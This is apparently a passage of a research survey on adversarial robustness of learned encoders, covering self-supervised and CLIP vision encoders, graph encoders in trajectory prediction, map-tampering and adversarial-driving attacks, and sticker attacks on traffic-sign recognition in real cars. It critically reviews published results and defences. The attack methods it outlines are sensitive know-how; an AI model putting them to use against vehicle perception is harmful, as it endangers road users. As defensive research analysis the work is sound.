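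If this is right, a head inherits weakness because training gives weight to fragile features that improve accuracy on clean pictures. The same explanation suggests that a head does not inherit every weakness. A texture that separates cats from dogs may be useless for reading speed limits, so a sign-reading head would give it little weight, and an attack on that texture would do no harm.

The account fits self-supervised encoders less well. On this account, non-robust features are a property of the data, so they should be useful to any learning method. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) cites evidence that they are less useful in contrastive learning, in filling in hidden patches, and in diffusion models, which suggests that they are partly a product of training with labels. *Adversarial Robustness of Self-Supervised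 Learning Features* (Mehlman and Narayanan, 2025) also reports that features from contrastive learning resist perturbations better than supervised ones.

More resistant is a low bar, though. DINOv2 learned without labels, and an encoder-only attack still took its classification accuracy to 0.1%.

### Seven self-supervised encoders and a supervised one

Çağatan and colleagues presented the broadest comparison at ICCV in 2025. Their main experiments used eight ResNet50 encoders of the same size, all trained on ImageNet, seven of them without labels. They attacked each one as an ImageNet classifier, then as a frozen encoder with linear probes for other datasets, a segmentation model and an object detector built on it. The classification attacks included both perturbations made for each image and universal ones, which use a single pattern for the whole dataset. The figures below are scores before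 and after attack.

| Encoder | ImageNet | Linear probes | Segmentation (Pascal VOC) | Detection (INRIA Person) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 71.2 → 36.5 | 80.3 → 37.8 | 76.9 → 20.5 | 88.4 → 21.9 |
| BYOL | 74.6 → 38.9 | 78.7 → 36.6 | 76.7 → 19.0 | 87.4 → 17.3 |
| DINO | 75.3 → 34.2 | 80.7 → 35.6 | 77.0 → 18.9 | 87.6 → 22.0 |
| MoCoV3 | 74.6 → 40.5 | 80.5 → 40.3 | 76.2 → 19.9 | 87.3 → 18.5 |
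| SimCLR | 68.9 → 32.1 | 73.1 → 33.0 | 75.6 → 19.3 | 87.7 → 13.1 |
| SwAV | 75.3 → 32.6 | 79.2 → 32.4 | 76.5 → 19.2 | 86.6 → 20.5 |
| VICReg | 71.3 → 37.0 | 79.9 → 37.7 | 77.9 → 20.5 | 88.4 → 14.0 |
| Supervised | 76.1 → 34.5 | 74.6 → 31.2 | 74.2 → 16.5 | 86.1 → 18.0 |

Çağatan and colleagues' ImageNet results don't quite support their claim that self-supervised encoders are consistently more robust than supervised ones. MoCoV3 lost 46% of its accuracy and the supervised encoder 55%, but DINO also lost 55% and SwAV lost 57%. The training method matters more here than whether it uses labels, and so does the attack. Under one-step FGSM on linear probes for CIFAR-10, the supervised encoder lost the least accuracy (53%) and SwAV the most (79%).

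Encoders that lost more to attacks on ImageNet also lost more under linear probes, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Even with only eight encoders, this is good evidence that systems inherit an encoder's weakness when it stays frozen. Full fine-tuning narrowed the gap between supervised and self-supervised encoders and reduced the average loss from attacks on individual pictures from 60% to 49%. The correlation fell to 0.12 for those attacks but stayed at 0.88 for universal patterns. This counts against fine-tuning as a defence, because universal patterns are more practical for an attacker, who can prepare one once, before seeing the scene.

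They also measured how far the head's scores rotate for a given rotation of the embedding. With linear probes, this ratio explained 56% to 85% of the differences in accuracy lost to FGSM. On CIFAR-10, SwAV's scores rotated about three times as much as its embeddings. SimCLR's rotated 1.5 times as much, and SimCLR lost far less accuracy. As the margin calculation implies, similar changes in the embedding can reduce accuracy by very different amounts depending on the head.

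Every encoder did badly in segmentation and detection, with losses between 73% and 85%, except on COCO, a larger detection dataset. Losses there ranged from 50% for Barlow Twins to 67% for the supervised encoder, so Barlow Twins kept some advantage. Çağatan and colleagues suggest that attacks on segmentation mainly affect the segmentation module, not the encoder. Similar losses across encoders can't establish that, because the encoders may all be equally weak at the level of patches, or the attacks may be strong enough to defeat any model. In Pulfer and colleagues' experiment, an attack that didn't target the segmentation module reduced the segmentation score from 81.4 to 11.6. Whatever the cause, a vehicle developer who picked the encoder with the best ImageNet robustness would have gained almost nothing in segmentation.

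### Hardening the encoder

If products inherit an encoder's weakness, repairing the encoder once might repair them all. Two early attempts, RoCL and ACL, both from 2020, added attacks to contrastive training. The attacker alters a picture to raise the contrastive loss, and training lowers it again. The later DeACL first trains an ordinary encoder, then trains a robust one to reproduce the ordinary embeddings under attack. Çağatan and colleagues report that these methods still trail supervised adversarial training. Petrov and Kwiatkowska's results with MOCOv2 also suggest that repair is difficult, since long impersonation attacks still worked after fine-tuning.

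Current work mostly starts from CLIP. TeCoA trains the vision encoder to match attacked ImageNet pictures with the right class name. FARE, introduced in *Robust CLIP* (2024), needs no labels or text. It keeps a frozen copy $g_0$ of the original encoder and trains the new one, $g$, to minimise

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|g(x+\delta)-g_0(x)\big\|_2^2$$

This approach is attractive because it compares the attacked embedding with the original one. If the distance from the original clean embedding to the attacked one is smaller than its distance to an existing linear head's decision boundary, the head gives the same answer as before. A developer can then replace the encoder and keep everything built on it.

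In practice, training with large perturbations also shifts the clean embeddings, and accuracy drops. *LORE* adds an explicit limit on that shift:

$$\|g(x)-g_0(x)\|_2^2 \le \rho\,\|g_0(x)\|_2^2$$

In its tests, this gave a better trade-off than adding a simple penalty to FARE. With $\rho=0.1$, one of the settings tested, a clean embedding can still move by up to 32% of its length, enough to change its cosine similarity with a fixed vector by about 0.32. The limit alone therefore wouldn't protect a face check with a tight threshold, and training enforces the limit only approximately.

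Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, compared several methods on a small CLIP encoder and 14 datasets. They tested perturbations of at most 1/255, using PGD and AutoAttack, a standard combination of stronger attacks. Their method, AdvFLYP, trains on a million captioned images from the web, attacks them using CLIP's original contrastive loss, and penalises large shifts in the embeddings and scores.

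| Method | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.0% | 3.1% | 0.05% |
| FARE | 59.5% | 21.9% | 21.0% |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 33.8% | 32.2% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.3% | 35.9% | 33.9% |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.3% | 37.9% | 0.07% |
| AdvFLYP | 55.8% | 39.2% | 37.7% |

AdvFLYP loses 6 points of clean accuracy and gains 38 points under attacks with a budget of 1/255, a real improvement. But that budget is very small, and at 4/255 its accuracy under AutoAttack is about 4%. TGA-ZSR, which trains the model to attend to the right part of the image, looks like the best of the older methods under PGD, but its accuracy collapses completely under AutoAttack.

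Fine-tuning on ImageNet also makes encoders more robust mostly on ImageNet. Xing and colleagues found that PMG-AFT kept 39% accuracy under PGD on ImageNet but 3% on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs of the same kinds of objects. AdvFLYP kept only 4% there. None of the 14 datasets consists of traffic signs or faces.

The largest gains come from including attacks in the original training. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder called ΔCLIP this way on web-scale data. On ImageNet at 4/255, it reached 60.0% robust accuracy, compared with 35.4% for FARE and 0% for a standard CLIP. Its clean accuracy was 74.8%, slightly below the standard model's 76.6%.

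The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because ΔCLIP is a larger network with different training data. Wang and colleagues report little or no loss of accuracy on clean pictures, which is fair for ImageNet. On the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, however, clean accuracy was 46.1%, against 77.5% for the standard CLIP. Vehicle cameras also produce difficult photographs, so I'd give that gap more weight than the 2-point difference.

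Gains in an encoder's robustness reach the systems built on it. Wang and colleagues found that LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, was more robust with ΔCLIP as its vision encoder than with FARE. Training LLaVA itself on attacked pictures helped further. The same training broke down completely with an ordinary CLIP encoder. In this case, at least, the layers above the encoder could not make up for its weakness.

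Wang and colleagues estimate that adversarial training takes 5 to 10 times as much computing time as ordinary training, which explains why most groups settle for a short round of fine-tuning. Some developers can't easily do even that. *Dithering Defense* (2026) gives the example of PaliGemma, whose vision encoder is frozen, and argues that hardening the encoder would mean retraining the whole model. This seems too strong, since FARE was designed to avoid such retraining, but the replacement encoder has to be close enough to the original to work with the rest of the model.

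Making an encoder more robust to attacks doesn't always reduce its accuracy. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, CLIP encoders fine-tuned for robustness were 3 to 7 points better than the originals, on unattacked images, at judging which of two pictures looks more like a third. This improvement helps systems that compare pictures but is less useful to a system that has to read a damaged sign.

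Using a larger encoder does not remove the weakness. In image retrieval, Pulfer and colleagues found that attacks cut DINOv2's scores on the easy queries from above 80 to 7.4 for the largest version and 0.6 for the smallest. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) reports the opposite order for detecting defects in manufactured objects, with the larger versions scoring 6 to 13 points below the small one even with a defence in place.

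### Vision-language models in driving

One recent paper, whose title calls vision-language models inherently robust, seems to contradict much of this. MohajerAnsari and colleagues fine-tuned six of these models, which combine a vision encoder with a language model, for three driving tasks: recognising German traffic signs, choosing a steering direction, and detecting cars. According to the paper, performance under attack fell by 33% to 74% for conventional networks, but by less than 8% on average for the vision-language models, which had no adversarial training.

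The reported average is slightly off. Across all models and tasks in the published table, the mean loss is 8.7 points when each model handles one task and 8.3 when it handles all three. On traffic signs, the mean losses are 12.7 and 11.2 points. The text also gives the accuracy of NVILA, the strongest model, on attacked signs as near 98%, while the table lists 86% and 91%. These discrepancies matter more because the attacks were not aimed at the models under test.

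MohajerAnsari and colleagues used three existing physical attacks in a black-box setting, each designed against a different kind of system. The first casts an optimised shadow on a sign to fool sign classifiers, the second puts a dirty-looking patch on the road to fool lane-centring systems, and the third covers cars in a camouflage pattern to fool object detectors such as YOLOv3. The paper describes no attack that uses the gradients of a vision-language model or its encoder, so it measures how well attacks on other networks transfer.

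Results for the conventional networks in the same paper suggest how much that matters. The shadow attack reduced accuracy to 1.8% for a sign classifier from the original attack research, but only to 56% for YOLOv5, a newer network. The car camouflage reduced YOLOv3 to 2.5% and YOLOv5 to 62%. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different experiments, and it does not show that YOLOv5 is inherently robust.

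Attacks on the encoders themselves give more direct reasons for doubt. The LLaVA models in the study use a CLIP encoder, and NVILA's encoder is based on SigLIP. Pulfer and colleagues' encoder-only attack reduced CLIP's classification accuracy to almost zero, and their attack on SigLIP inside PaliGemma cut the standard captioning score from 131 to 16. Fine-tuning for driving may have changed the encoders enough to weaken such attacks. Testing this would require an adaptive attack, one designed against the fine-tuned model.

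The study shows that a road patch or shadow prepared for a conventional system will often fail against a vision-language model, so running the two side by side, as MohajerAnsari and colleagues propose, could catch attacks made for only one of them. Adversarial training, the conventional defence, raised YOLOv5's accuracy on shadowed signs from 56% to 69% but lowered it on ordinary signs from 95% to 74%.

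Speed is another obstacle. NVILA took 80 milliseconds per image on a data-centre GPU, just under the 100 that driving systems aim for, and LLaVA-7B took 851. Even NVILA, at its best, misread about 9% of the shadowed signs, even though the shadows had been designed to fool other networks.

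## Graph representations of traffic scenes

Once a vehicle has detected and tracked the objects around it, the prediction step can use a list of road users and their recent positions instead of pixels, usually together with a map of the lanes. Road users react to one another (a driver turning left waits for oncoming traffic), so many predictors encode the scene as a graph, which records who might influence whom. Most research on attacks and defences for graph encoders assumes an attacker who can edit the graph directly, which a driver on the road can't do.

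### A graph of three cars

A graph consists of nodes, here the cars, and edges, which link pairs of nodes. Each node has attributes such as position and speed. A graph encoder computes an embedding for every node by message passing, in which each node combines its own attributes with those of its neighbours. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Adversarially Robust Representation Learning on Graphs*, use a common form:

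$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j\in N(i)} \frac{x_j\,\Theta}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\Big)$$

$N(i)$ contains node $i$ and its neighbours, $d_i$ is the number of nodes in $N(i)$, $x_j$ holds the attributes of node $j$, and $\Theta$ contains the learned weights.

Suppose cars A, B and C drive in a row at 10, 12 and 20 metres per second, with edges between A and B and between B and C. To make the effect easier to see, let each car's embedding be the plain average of its own speed and its neighbours' speeds, instead of a weighted sum.

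| Scene | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds before message passing | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| After one step | 11 | 14 | 16 |
| After one step, with A's speed raised to 13 | 12.5 | 15 | 16 |
| After one step, with edge A–B removed | 10 | 16 | 16 |
| After one step, with edge A–C added | 14 | 14 | 14 |

Raising A's speed also changes B's embedding, even though B's own behavior hasn't changed. C's embedding stays the same after one step because C has no edge to A. A second step carries the change through B and raises C's embedding from 15 to 15.5. An encoder with more steps spreads a change further through the graph.

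Changing an edge can do more damage than changing an attribute. Adding an edge between A and C gives all three cars the same embedding, so no head can identify the fast car from it. Learned weights and richer attributes make such a collapse unlikely in practice, but the same mechanism can still make the embeddings more similar.

### How predictors build their graphs

VectorNet, which researchers at Waymo and Google introduced in 2020, turns each lane boundary and each past trajectory into a chain of short vectors. It computes one embedding per chain and then passes messages between all the chains. Trajectron++ uses a directed graph of road users, so it can represent one car influencing another without being influenced in return, and it accounts for vehicle dynamics. GRIP++ combines graph convolutions, a form of message passing, with a model of how the scene changes over time. Trajectron++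 and GRIP++ both link road users that are close to each other.

Graphs can also represent lanes as nodes. In a predictor called PGP, each node is a short piece of a lane's centre line, with its position, direction and two yes-or-no attributes for stop lines and crosswalks, according to *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks* by Zheng, Ying and colleagues. PGP then mixes the features of nearby vehicles into the lane nodes. Trajectron++ can also use a map, but it processes the map as an image. It crops the map around each car, rotates it to match the car's heading, and runs an image network on it. Trajectron++'s embedding of a car can therefore have the weaknesses of both a graph encoder and an image encoder.

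### Graph representation vulnerability

Xu and colleagues adapted representation vulnerability, which Zhu and colleagues had defined for images, to graphs. Let $S=(A,X)$, where the adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 for every linked pair of nodes and a 0 for every other pair, and $X$ holds the attributes. For an encoder $g$ and a budget $\tau$, graph representation vulnerability is

$$\mathrm{GRV}_\tau(g) = I(S;g(S)) - \inf_{S' \text{ within } \tau \text{ of } S} I(S';g(S'))$$

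The formula is the same as for images, but it is harder to compute because an edge either exists or doesn't, so PGD can't change it by a small step. Xu and colleagues let each entry of the adjacency matrix take any value between 0 and 1 during the attack, follow the gradient, and then randomly sample an actual graph from the result.

The attack budget is also hard to define, because there is no obvious way to compare adding an edge with changing an attribute by 0.1. Xu and colleagues therefore set separate budgets for edges and attributes. In their tests, the attacker could change a number of edges equal to 20% of those in the graph, and could change each attribute by up to 0.1, except in a dataset that had no attributes of its own.

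Low vulnerability alone does not make an encoder useful. An encoder that gives every graph the same embedding has zero vulnerability because it has no information to lose. The same is true of images, but Xu and colleagues designed their training to account for it. Training maximises the information that survives the worst attack while the estimated vulnerability is above a small threshold, and switches to maximising ordinary information when it falls below.

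The tests of the encoder used three datasets. Cora and Citeseer are citation networks, with documents as nodes and citations as edges, and Polblogs is a network of linked political blogs. The encoder was trained without labels. Simple models then used its embeddings to classify nodes, predict links between nodes, and sort nodes into communities. The scores below are for attacked graphs, and higher is better. DGI is a standard encoder that also maximises mutual information but has no defence against attacks.

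| Task | Dataset | DGI | Best competing method | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node classification | Cora | 69.3 | 69.4 | 70.7 |
| | Citeseer | 53.2 | 57.1 | 58.4 |
| | Polblogs | 75.2 | 81.6 | 82.7 |
| Link prediction | Cora | 68.6 | 68.6 | 69.2 |
| | Citeseer | 57.6 | 61.3 | 59.8 |
| | Polblogs | 91.2 | 91.2 | 91.8 |
| Community detection | Cora | 30.3 | 35.0 | 41.4 |
| | Citeseer | 8.5 | 11.5 | 23.6 |
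| | Polblogs | 6.0 | 13.0 | 14.8 |

Xu and colleagues report an average improvement of 16.5% over existing methods across three tasks, but nearly all of it comes from community detection, where the gain is 45.8%, compared with 1.8% each for link prediction and node classification. The link prediction figure is wrong because it leaves out a version of DGI that randomly drops edges during training, which scored 61.3 on Citeseer. Including it turns the average gain on that task into a loss of 0.3%. The node classification gains are about one point, and on Cora the best competing method varied by 2.8 points between runs.

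The measure has a theoretical weakness as well. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Enhanced Robustness in Unsupervised Graph Representation Learning*, split the information that an embedding $Z'$ carries about an attacked graph $S'$ into two parts:

$$I(S';Z') = I(S;Z') + I(S';Z'\,|\,S)$$

The first part is information about the original graph $S$, and the second is information about the attacker's changes. An encoder that recorded only which edges the attacker added could score well on the total while being useless. Zhou and colleagues raised the same objection for images, but their split was approximate. This one is exact as long as the encoder sees only the attacked graph. Wang, Luo and colleagues train their encoder to keep the first part and discard the second.

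### Attacking and certifying graph contrastive learning

Contrastive training works on graphs much as it does on images. It makes two random variants of a graph by dropping edges and hiding attributes, then pulls each node's two embeddings together and pushes different nodes' embeddings apart. *Unsupervised Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Loss Back-propagation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) attacks this process without labels. Its method, CLGA, calculates how adding or removing each possible edge would change the contrastive loss. It flips the edge that should raise the loss most, retrains the encoder, and repeats.

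A random variant can make an unimportant edge look important. If an edge is present in one variant and missing from the other, the loss has a large gradient for it because the variants disagree. The gradients from the two variants have opposite signs, so CLGA adds them and they mostly cancel. It does this for several pairs of variants before it chooses an edge.

On Cora, node classification accuracy was 73.2% after CLGA changed 1% of the edges and 68.1% after it changed 10% (about 530 edges). With 10% changed, accuracy was 76.7% under an older label-free attack and 61.7% under Metattack, which uses labels. In link prediction on the same dataset, CLGA did slightly more damage than Metattack, which suggests that an attack on the embedding carries over to different tasks better than an attack designed for a single task. CLGA is a poisoning attack, meaning that the attacker changes the graph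 before training. The closest equivalent in driving would be tampering with the recorded scenes used to train a predictor.

*Certifiably Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) provides a robustness certificate against attacks after training. Its method, RES, is a form of randomized smoothing that deletes edges instead of adding Gaussian noise. RES makes many copies of the graph, removes each edge from each copy with probability $\beta$, and takes a majority vote over the classifications of the copies. If the attacker has added $k$ edges, RES removes all of them from a given copy with probability $\beta^k$, and that copy is then no different from a copy of the clean graph.

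On OGB-arxiv, a large citation network, RES certified that 43.96% of nodes would be classified correctly even if an attacker added any ten or fewer edges. Its accuracy without an attack was 65.2%. Under an actual attack that changed 10% of the edges, its accuracy was 58.3%, compared with 55.7% for the same encoder without RES.

The theorem can certify a vote, even a unanimous one, only if $\beta^k$ is above one half. For ten added edges, $\beta$ must exceed 0.933, so the encoder has to work with fewer than 7% of the edges. That can be enough in a citation network, where a document's words are strong evidence of its topic. In a traffic scene, it would leave most cars with no neighbours, and the predictor would lose the interactions that the graph was meant to capture. The certificate also covers only added edges, not removed edges or changed attributes such as speed.

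### What an attacker on the road can change

A vehicle computes a new graph from what its sensors perceive, whereas the edges of a citation network are stored in a database, and an attacker with access can add or delete any of them. To change the vehicle's graph, an attacker has to drive a car, move objects, corrupt the map or fool the sensors. Attacks on cameras and laser scanners are a separate subject.

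The standard graph budgets therefore describe the threat poorly. A budget of 20% of the edges allows no edge changes in the three-car graph, which has only two edges, yet a driver could easily remove one. If the predictor links cars within 30 metres of each other and A is 29.8 metres behind B, A's driver can delete the edge by dropping back 30 centimetres. But the driver can't choose attributes freely, because a car's position, speed and heading must be consistent from one moment to the next.

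Some identification systems also use graphs, and the attacker's choice of edges is limited there too. Some gait recognition systems, which identify people by the way they walk, represent a person as a graph of joints. Anatomy fixes the edges, so an attacker can only change where the software places the joints. Some programs that sort photographs by person link similar face embeddings into a graph. An altered photograph could then gain edges to a stranger's pictures, and message passing would spread the error to unaltered photographs.

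### Attacks by driving

Researchers usually score trajectory predictors by average displacement error, the mean distance in metres between the predicted and actual paths. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Qingzhao Zhang, Hu and colleagues altered the past positions of a nearby car and raised prediction error by more than 150%. To keep the altered paths plausible, they scaled down the changes until speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration stayed within limits taken from the dataset.

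Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) tested this method again, along with others, on 1,024 left turns that 16 people made in a driving simulator. The turning car was the attacker, and an automated car approached from the opposite direction. Trajectron++ used 1.2 seconds of the turning car's path to predict the next 1.2 seconds. No attack could move the observed path by more than 0.9 metres.

| Attack | Average error (m) | Average acceleration (m/s²) |
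|---|---|---|
| None | 0.115 | 0.5 |
| Positions, with no limits on motion | 4.05 | 53.4 |
| Positions, with the limits of the 2022 study | 3.07 | 49.4 |
| Acceleration and steering | 1.03 | 1.7 |
| Acceleration and steering, future path also limited | 0.25 | 0.9 |

The position attacks required accelerations of 50 m/s², about five times that of gravity, and turns with a radius under 5 centimetres. Most of their apparent success came from feeding the predictor paths that no vehicle could drive, which a simple filter could reject.

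The last two rows come from Schumann and colleagues' method, which changes the car's acceleration (by at most 2 m/s²) and steering instead of its positions, then calculates the resulting path. In the final row, the method also limits the car's future path. Without that limit, the car's altered approach might make the left turn impossible. The car would then go somewhere else, and a prediction that looked wrong against the original recording might be right about what the car would do.

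It doesn't follow that the figure of 150% is meaningless. The simulator data contained several collisions with extreme accelerations, and Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that these loosened the limits in their test of the older method. The sampling rate matters as well. Shifting a single position by 10 centimetres changes the implied acceleration by

$$\frac{2 \times 0.1}{(\Delta t)^2}$$

which is 20 m/s² when the positions are 0.1 seconds apart, as they were here, but only 0.8 m/s² when they are 0.5 seconds apart. Common datasets such as nuScenes use the longer interval, so position attacks on them can be much closer to something a person could drive.

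Schumann and colleagues also designed an attack in which the turning car hits the automated one while the model predicts a harmless path. More than 70% of the altered paths led to a collision that the model did not predict, with 1.2 seconds or less to react. We can learn little about the encoder from this result. In the versions that changed acceleration and steering, the observed path's maximum deviation from the original averaged only 5 to 7 centimetres, and the predictions were as accurate as usual for the original future. In effect, the attacker drives normally and then swerves, which a human driver couldn't have foreseen either.

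*DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with less knowledge, who has no gradients and learns only whether an altered path has fooled the predictor, for example by shifting the predicted path more than 2 metres sideways. The attack starts from a heavily altered path that fools the predictor and moves it step by step towards the original, keeping only the steps that still fool the predictor. A vehicle model then checks whether a car could drive the resulting path.

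With up to 1,000 queries per scene, the attack succeeded in 76% to 81% of cases against GRIP++ and Trajectron++ on two datasets. When Trajectron++ also had a map, the rate fell to 41%, probably because a map makes a sudden departure from the lane implausible. But when the attack aimed only to make predictions inaccurate, the average error roughly doubled with or without the map. With the map, it rose from 1.99 to 4.05 metres.

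These conditions are less realistic than Li and colleagues claim. A car in traffic doesn't reveal its predictions, and the scene doesn't repeat 1,000 times with every other road user in the same place. The yes-or-no answer also depends on comparing the full prediction with the attacking car's recorded path. An attacker would need a copy of the predictor, or a good substitute, and would have to prepare the manoeuvre offline and then find a similar scene. Li and colleagues tested only recorded scenes, and nobody drove the altered paths.

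### Attacks through the map

Driving an adversarial path puts the attacker at risk of a crash. Zheng and colleagues studied an attacker who instead alters the map on the server that vehicles download it from. The attack moved lane nodes by up to 1 metre for predictors that use lane graphs, and slightly changed pixel values or flipped a few pixels for those that use map images. The figures below are average errors in metres on nuScenes.

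| Predictor | Map format | No attack | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | Picture | 2.37 | 4.43 | 2.71 |
| AgentFormer | Picture | 1.45 | 2.59 | 1.70 |
| PGP | Lane graph | 0.94 | 1.61 | 1.26 |
| LaPred | Lane graph | 1.22 | 1.73 | 1.41 |

The white-box attack, which made small continuous changes, raised average error by 42% to 87%, and the black-box attack raised it by 14% to 34%. Errors at the end of the predicted path grew more than the average error. In one scene, the altered map made PGP predict a lane change by a car that was staying in its lane.

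Zheng and colleagues also come closest to showing that the weakness is in the encoder. LaPred's first layer combines neighbouring points along each lane, which smooths out small displacements. When they removed this layer and retrained the model, the same attack raised average error by 108% instead of 55%. The other trajectory studies measure only the final prediction, so it is unclear whether the fragility they find comes from the embedding or the decoder.

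Smoothing the map before encoding only partly protected PGP and LaPred. On map images, a standard filter that removes details smaller than 3 by 3 pixels reduced Trajectron++'s error under attack from 2.05 to 1.32 metres, almost the same as without an attack. The filter takes little compute and is worth using, but an attacker who knew about it could look for larger changes that it doesn't remove. A digital signature on the map would be a more direct defence, because it would expose any later alteration except one by somebody who controls the server and its signing key.

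### Smoothing as a defence

Randomized smoothing needs no retraining, so it is an attractive defence for predictors too. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) test it in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*. They add random noise to the attacking car's observed path, run the predictor on 20 noisy copies, and average the predictions. They add the noise either to the positions or to control inputs such as acceleration. The attacks follow the 2025 method, which produces paths a real car could drive. They use data from the simulated left turns (L-GAP) and from rounD, a set of recordings from German roundabouts.

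The table gives average errors in metres without an attack and under attacks of two sizes, with the smallest amount of noise in the study. ADAPT is a second predictor.

| Predictor and data | Smoothing | No attack | 0.25 m | 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, rounD | None | 0.12 | 4.99 | 6.34 |
| | Positions | 0.34 | 1.41 | 2.71 |
| | Controls, also during training | 0.38 | 0.49 | 1.10 |
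| Trajectron++, L-GAP | None | 0.47 | 0.66 | 2.06 |
| | Positions | 0.47 | 0.64 | 2.02 |
| ADAPT, rounD | None | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| | Controls | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | None | 1.17 | 1.87 | 2.95 |
| | Controls | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.43 |

The first row shows that drivable attacks can be harmful. On the roundabouts, an attack limited to 25 centimetres multiplied Trajectron++'s error by 43 but raised ADAPT's by only 22%. The choice of predictor can matter more than the defence. Against the largest attacks on rounD, ADAPT without smoothing did better than Trajectron++ with any version of smoothing.

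Smoothing removed most of the damage to Trajectron++ on the roundabouts but almost none on the left turns. On ordinary data, it reduced accuracy at most marginally in three of the four combinations, but every version at least doubled the error of Trajectron++ on rounD, where the smallest increase was from 0.12 to 0.30 metres. Schumann and colleagues' conclusion that the loss of accuracy is at most marginal therefore does not hold for that combination. A vehicle would have the larger error all the time in return for protection against a rare event.

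One possible cause is the averaging. If half of the noisy copies lead to a prediction that a car will turn left and half that it will go straight, the average is a path between the two that no driver would take. A planner would probably work better with both predictions and their probabilities.

The results under attack may also be too optimistic. With smoothing, ADAPT's error on the left turns was lower under 1-metre attacks than under 0.25-metre attacks, which suggests that the larger attack didn't find the worst case. Schumann and colleagues don't state whether they optimised the attacks against the smoothed predictor, and they calculated no certificates, so an adaptive attack could cause larger errors than those reported.

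## From a perception error to a driving error

The trajectory studies measured errors in metres, and most research on traffic signs counts misread images. Neither measure shows what the car will do. An attack has *model-level* success when it makes one model give a wrong output, such as when a detector misses a stop sign in one video frame. It has *system-level* success when it changes what the whole vehicle does, for example by making it drive through the junction.

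Several steps lie between a perception error and a driving error. A typical camera records about 20 frames a second, so the model has many chances to correct a mistake. Tracking can keep an object in place when the detector briefly loses it, and some systems store a sign until the car has passed it. Sensor fusion may use lidar or radar to add an object the camera missed. Fixed rules in the planner or controller sometimes override the model. Any of these steps can remove an error, but tracking and stored signs can also make one last longer.

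### The stop signs of 2017

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt et al., 2017) describes the best-known physical attack, which put a few black and white stickers on a real stop sign. In every laboratory image, the stickers made a classifier give the wrong answer that the attackers had chosen. In video from a moving vehicle, the attack worked in 84.8% of frames.

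Other researchers already doubted that such attacks mattered on the road. Earlier the same month, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, had reported that the physical attacks of the time didn't disrupt detection from a moving camera. They believed that a pattern works only at certain scales, so a car would misread a stop sign only from a small range of distances. They thought the problem might turn out to be a curiosity if nobody could make patterns that worked from most distances and angles.

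The sticker attack answered the objection about movement, but it targeted a classifier, which receives a picture already cropped to the sign. A vehicle has to find the sign first. Lu's group replied in October with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). By December, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, had themselves fooled two standard detectors, including with physical objects, although patterns that worked across a whole video sequence had to be large. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) similarly concluded that tracking makes attacks harder but doesn't stop carefully designed ones.

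### Counting frames

Suppose an attack hides a sign in each frame with probability 0.9, the frames are independent, and the car remembers a sign after detecting it once. The attack then has to succeed in every frame. Over 20 frames, the probability of that is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

Now suppose an attacker puts up a false sign that the model accepts in only one frame out of ten. A single acceptance is enough, and the probability of at least one is

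$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

If success in each frame is independent, an attack that hides a sign in 90% of frames will usually fail to hide it for 20 frames in a row, while an attack that needs to succeed in only one of those frames will usually work even at a 10% success rate per frame. Twenty frames is about a second of video. At 30 miles per hour, a car takes 2.2 seconds, or about 45 frames, to cover the last 30 metres before a sign, and the first attack's chance of hiding the sign throughout falls below 1%.

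Real frames aren't independent, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If fooling the model in one frame meant fooling it in all 20, then 20 frames would protect the car no better than one, and the two attacks would succeed 90% and 10% of the time. Assuming independence can therefore underestimate an attack's success, but it can also overestimate it. A patch that always works in 18 frames and always fails in the two nearest the sign has the same average success rate of 0.9, yet it never hides the sign from a car with this kind of memory.

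The rule for accepting a sign matters just as much, because changing it to make one attack harder makes the other easier. Suppose the car accepts a sign only after three detections in a row. If frames are independent, the false sign's chance of being accepted falls from 88% to under 2%, while the hiding attack's chance of success rises from 12% to over 98%.

### Four cars on a parking roof

Until recently, almost nobody had tested these attacks on cars that people can buy. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the manufacturers, they say only that the four were among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Two could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limit signs, which gave five pairs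 of car and sign type.

The team tested three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from detectors: RP2 (from Eykholt's group), SIB and FTE. They made two versions of each attack, one with each of two public detectors that stood in for the cars' unknown models. Testing these on five pairs of car and sign gave 30 combinations. The team drove each car past each altered sign three times, on sunny afternoons, at 5 miles per hour. An attack counted as a success if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which meant before passing a stop sign or on passing a speed limit sign.

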